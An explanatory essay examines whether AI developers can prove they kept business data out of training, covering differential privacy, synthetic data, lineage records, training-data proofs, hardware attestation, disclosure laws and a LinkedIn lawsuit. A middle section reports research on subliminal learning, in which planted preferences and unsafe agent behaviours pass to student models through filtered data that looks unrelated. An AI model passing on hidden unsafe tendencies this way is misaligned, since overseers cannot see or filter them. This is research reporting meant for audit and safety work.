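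The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If each conversation is a record and ε is 0.1, a firm with 50 conversations has a combined ε of up to 5, which would allow the 10% chance to rise to about 99%. A developer that wanted to protect the firm would have to treat everything the firm sent as one record.

Differential privacy does not match the contractual promise exactly. A developer that trained on the ledger with a tiny ε would break the literal promise, even though the ledger had almost no effect on the model. A developer could also keep the ledger out of training while its engineers acted on what they had learned from reading it. Differential privacy would not limit that influence, because it covers the training procedure and not the decisions people make before training starts.

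### Four indirect uses

The readings give different verdicts on four ways a developer might benefit from excluded data.

| Indirect use | No original records | No derived data | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks modeled on customers' prompts | Consistent | Breach | Breach |
| Filtering training data with a classifier trained on flagged chats | Consistent for the chatbot, breach for the classifier | Breach | Breach |
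| Fixing a failure seen in aggregate statistics | Consistent | Arguable | Breach, though one customer has little effect |
| Training on the outputs of a model that learned from the data | Consistent | Breach | Probably a breach |

Suppose an engineer creates the synthetic tasks by giving a model 1,000 business prompts and asking for a similar task based on each, with new names and figures. The accountant's request becomes a request to check a bakery's ledger in which the April insurance appears twice. Searching the training set for the client's name would find nothing, but a model trained on these tasks would still have practiced on the accountant's problem. Anthropic lists "data we generate internally" among its training sources. A customer can't tell from that description whether the data was based on real prompts.

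A classifier can affect a chatbot by changing what it trains on. Suppose a developer trained a safety classifier on the security consultant's flagged chat, as Anthropic's consumer terms allow even after an opt-out. If the classifier learned to mistake security testing for an attack, and the developer used it to filter training data, it might remove thousands of legitimate security manuals. The chatbot would then learn less about the consultant's field, even though it never trained on the chat. This example is hypothetical, since Anthropic describes its data filtering and its tools for spotting harmful content as separate activities.

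Aggregate statistics are the hardest case. Anthropic's Economic Index draws on anonymized API transcripts. Anthropic reports that correcting software errors was the most common API task in November 2025, accounting for one in ten records. It also found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The reports are economic research, but an engineer who read them could reasonably decide to train a model more on long debugging tasks.

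A single firm hardly affects such figures; one that supplied 1,000 of a million records could change any percentage by at most about 0.1 points. But business customers as a group determine the API figures entirely. A developer can therefore learn from these figures where its models fail businesses, without training on any firm's text. This weakens premise 4, that nothing replaces the missing data. A strict no-influence promise would require the developer to ignore these failures, which few customers would want.

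When one model learns from another's outputs, the case looks simple if those outputs contain the client's figures, because a search could find them. It is harder if the outputs contain nothing recognizable.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

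1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it often says "owl".

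*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts Cloud and colleagues' explanation that when two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs tends to move it toward the other model in general. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started with different random weights.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. They also found that the effect depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when they tested it with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The baseline was 8.9%.

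Feng and colleagues corrected the claim about LoRA by tuning the learning rate separately for each method. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Full training could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more examples. A developer that generates synthetic data in bulk might have that many, so full training is not a reliable safeguard.

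Tang and colleagues directly tested the effect of the starting point, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Pythia's developers had published versions of these models that differed only in starting weights, training data order, or both. Tang and colleagues trained students under many settings and counted those that showed a stronger preference than every student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
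|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but without it the effect was usually small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by another team, reports no transfer between 7-billion-parameter OLMo and Qwen models for three animals. A shared start matters in practice because developers often train a new version of a model from the same base as the old one. A new generation that starts from random weights should be less exposed.

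Reading the data might not reveal the problem. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models they tested. The signal can thus lie partly in how often ordinary numbers occur, so there may be no particular line to delete.

The effect also occurs in records of what AI agents do. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe tendencies passed to students through filtered records, even though the actions in those records were less consequential than an ordinary model's. However, the biased teacher's plans averaged about 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the ordinary model, so a simple text classifier could separate the two sets of records perfectly.

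These experiments used artificially planted traits, so they do not show how often real traits spread this way. They also tested whether tendencies spread, and did not show that number lists could carry a fact such as a client's rent. The more realistic worry is that a model that learned to flatter from user ratings could pass the habit to its successors through synthetic spreadsheets or code. OLMo 3 picked up its tendency to capitulate from answers written by Qwen models, so ordinary text can carry some traits between model families. To promise that no derived data entered training, a developer would have to know which models wrote its synthetic data and what those models were trained on.

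### Lineage records, logs and manifests

A lineage record lists where a file came from and what the developer made from it. With complete records, an auditor could trace the accountant's conversation back to the bakery's ledger. But an engineer who reads a customer's prompt and types a similar one from memory creates no recorded link, and a dishonest developer could enter a false source. *Attestream* (2026) describes a system for tracking data that a provider delivers to model developers, and notes a similar limit. The system can verify that a developer registered a model's digital fingerprint, but not that the fingerprint belongs to a real model trained on the delivered data.

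Privacy measures can also make training data harder to trace. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI said it had separated chats from users' accounts before using them to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anthropic does much the same with rated conversations. This protects users, but the developer can't simply look up an account to find out which of its conversations went into training.

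Access logs record who opened stored data and when. Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof log under its 30-day rule, and eligible customers can get access logs of their own. If a log covered every copy of the ledger and showed that nothing had read it before its deletion, that would rule out training on it. A log of human reviews alone would miss a program that copied conversations into a training folder. Even a complete log doesn't show what someone did with a file after opening it.

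A signed dataset manifest lists every file in a training set along with its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The developer signs the list digitally so that later changes to it can be detected. A firm could calculate its ledger's hash and look for a match. But changing one character produces a completely different hash, so a developer that reformatted the ledger would prevent a match without meaning to. A dishonest developer could also leave the file off the list.

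### Proving which data a model used

To rule out files missing from the manifest, the developer needs to show that it trained on the listed data and nothing else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check this:

1. The developer calculates a random seed from the hashes of all its data. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so changing even one document would change the order completely.
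2. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights.
3. A verifier checks a sample of the data against the saved versions. Models temporarily overfit to what they have just seen, so each part of the data should leave its strongest trace in the version saved right after it.
4. The verifier repeats any suspicious stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

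Sampling 1% of the data for the third step adds about 1.3% to the computation used in training, not counting any repeated stretches. The method is good at catching false claims about listed data. Secret additions are harder to catch because a verifier can't look for traces of data it doesn't know about. Repeating the stretch of training that included the secret data would expose it, but the verifier has to pick that stretch.

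In one test, Choi and colleagues secretly added a different kind of data to one stretch of training, and the weights moved suspiciously far. The addition was 5% of the stretch's roughly 490 million tokens, or about 25 million. A firm's ledgers might amount to 1 million tokens, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small additions. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data are not known in advance and user feedback can shape a model's behavior most directly.

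*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that records every training step. The developer's system logs fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after each step, links the entries cryptographically, and replays some steps at random. Small breaches remain the hardest to catch. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a developer that falsified the data for one step would escape detection 99% of the time, while one that did so for 500 steps would escape less than 1% of the time.

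For a model with about 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The system can also check a claim that a particular document was left out, which a business customer needs, but only if the verifier can see the training data as well as the model. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge the output of a disguised program that signs the records.

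Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can later ask questions about the dataset and receive answers with proofs, without seeing the data. Liu and Sharma consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. They cite one reported to take less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, but the larger Apertus model has 7,000 times as many. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model was trained on a particular approved dataset, but a customer with a no-training clause also needs to know that it was trained on nothing else.

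In hardware attestation, a processor measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so an outsider can check what is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that developers could use this to show that they had not trained on a prohibited dataset. In April it named the lack of support for several graphics chips working together as the main limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that protect and attest multiple chips, although frontier training can require thousands of them.

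*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the auditor still needs complete logs of the software and data. A developer could leave a training run on other machines out of the logs. It could also add the ledger to another file before loading that file. The chip's signature would still be valid, and the addition would go unnoticed unless someone examined the file.

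Attestation could also support the no-influence reading. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that a protected processor add the noise for differential privacy and recheck random samples of the work done by faster, unprotected chips. An auditor could then confirm a limit on how much each record influenced the model. Such a limit is more suitable for consumers who allow training than for businesses whose contracts forbid it.

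None of these proofs would reveal a problem with the bakery's ledger. The developer could list it honestly, train on it and pass every check, because the proofs establish which files a model was trained on, not what inspired those files. Only lineage records cover what inspired a file, and they depend on staff recording what they did.

### Certificates, disclosure laws and courts

Customers currently receive much less than this. OpenAI says a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside firm examines a company's controls, confirmed that its controls meet industry standards for security and confidentiality. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists further certifications, including several for international security standards. The audit and certifications are useful evidence that outsiders can't easily get at the ledger, but they provide little evidence about whether the developer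 moved it from one secure system to another for training.

Disclosure laws address training data directly but require only summaries. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what these summaries cover, including data sources, whether the data contains personal information, and how the developer used synthetic data. The EU's AI Act also requires a summary. A firm reading such a summary, like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, can learn that consumer chats went into a model, but not whether the firm's own ledger did.

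To find that out, the firm would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to ask whether a particular document is in the dataset. The summaries don't provide it. Shen and colleagues also distinguish checking that a developer used the data it disclosed from checking that it disclosed all the data it used. Secretly using the ledger would be a failure to disclose, which is very hard for outsiders to detect unless they know what to look for. The firm knows what to look for, so even a yes-or-no search would help it, provided the search covered the real dataset.

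A careless developer might also describe the bakery's ledger as synthetic data without mentioning that it was based on the customer's prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that challenges to inaccurate disclosures may have to come from people who know the facts, such as consumers, data workers and suppliers. For the bakery's ledger, that would probably mean an employee.

The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate broken privacy promises and demand internal documents. Penalties such as the model deletion in the Everalbum settlement deter dishonesty, but the agency has to suspect a breach before it can investigate. King and Saade (2026) conclude in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* that without clear rules, the public still depends largely on developers to protect privacy voluntarily.

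In a lawsuit, a judge can order a developer to let the other side's experts inspect its training data. This is probably the strongest method in use for original records, because experts can search for the ledger itself and concealing evidence carries penalties. However, Shen and colleagues note that searching for a document works less well when the text is short or resembles other material. Experts can search only the datasets the developer hands over. A search for the client's name would also miss the bakery's ledger. To find that ledger, experts would need lineage records, internal messages or testimony from the engineer who wrote it.

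### The LinkedIn messages

A short lawsuit against LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, shows what kind of evidence can end a dispute. Alessandro De La Torre, a LinkedIn user, sued on January 21, 2025, alleging that the company had shared Premium customers' private messages with third parties to train AI models. He cited a privacy setting, introduced in August 2024, that had opted users in automatically, according to Bloomberg Law's *Claims That LinkedIn Trained AI With Personal Data Are Scrapped* (2025).

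De La Torre withdrew the case nine days later. His lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, said LinkedIn "has shown us evidence that it did not use their private messages" for training, as PYMNTS's *LinkedIn AI Training Data Lawsuit Dismissed* reports. LinkedIn said it had never shared the messages for that purpose. *LinkedIn Exposed Premium Members' InMail Messages to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that the court papers give no reason for the withdrawal. De La Torre kept the right to sue again.

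Wade-Scott's statement is better evidence than LinkedIn's denial, since he had a reason to continue the case if the evidence he saw was weak. But no judge ruled on that evidence, and the public accounts don't describe it. It could have been an access log, a search of a dataset or an engineer's explanation, and each would leave different gaps. His statement also concerned the messages themselves, so it would still be true if LinkedIn had trained a model on labels or summaries made from them.

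Wade-Scott blamed the confusion on LinkedIn's "belated disclosures" about what it used for training. A business customer could negotiate for similar evidence in advance instead of relying on a lawsuit. Its contract could define "your data" to include derived data, and give an independent auditor the right to inspect lineage records as well as the training set.
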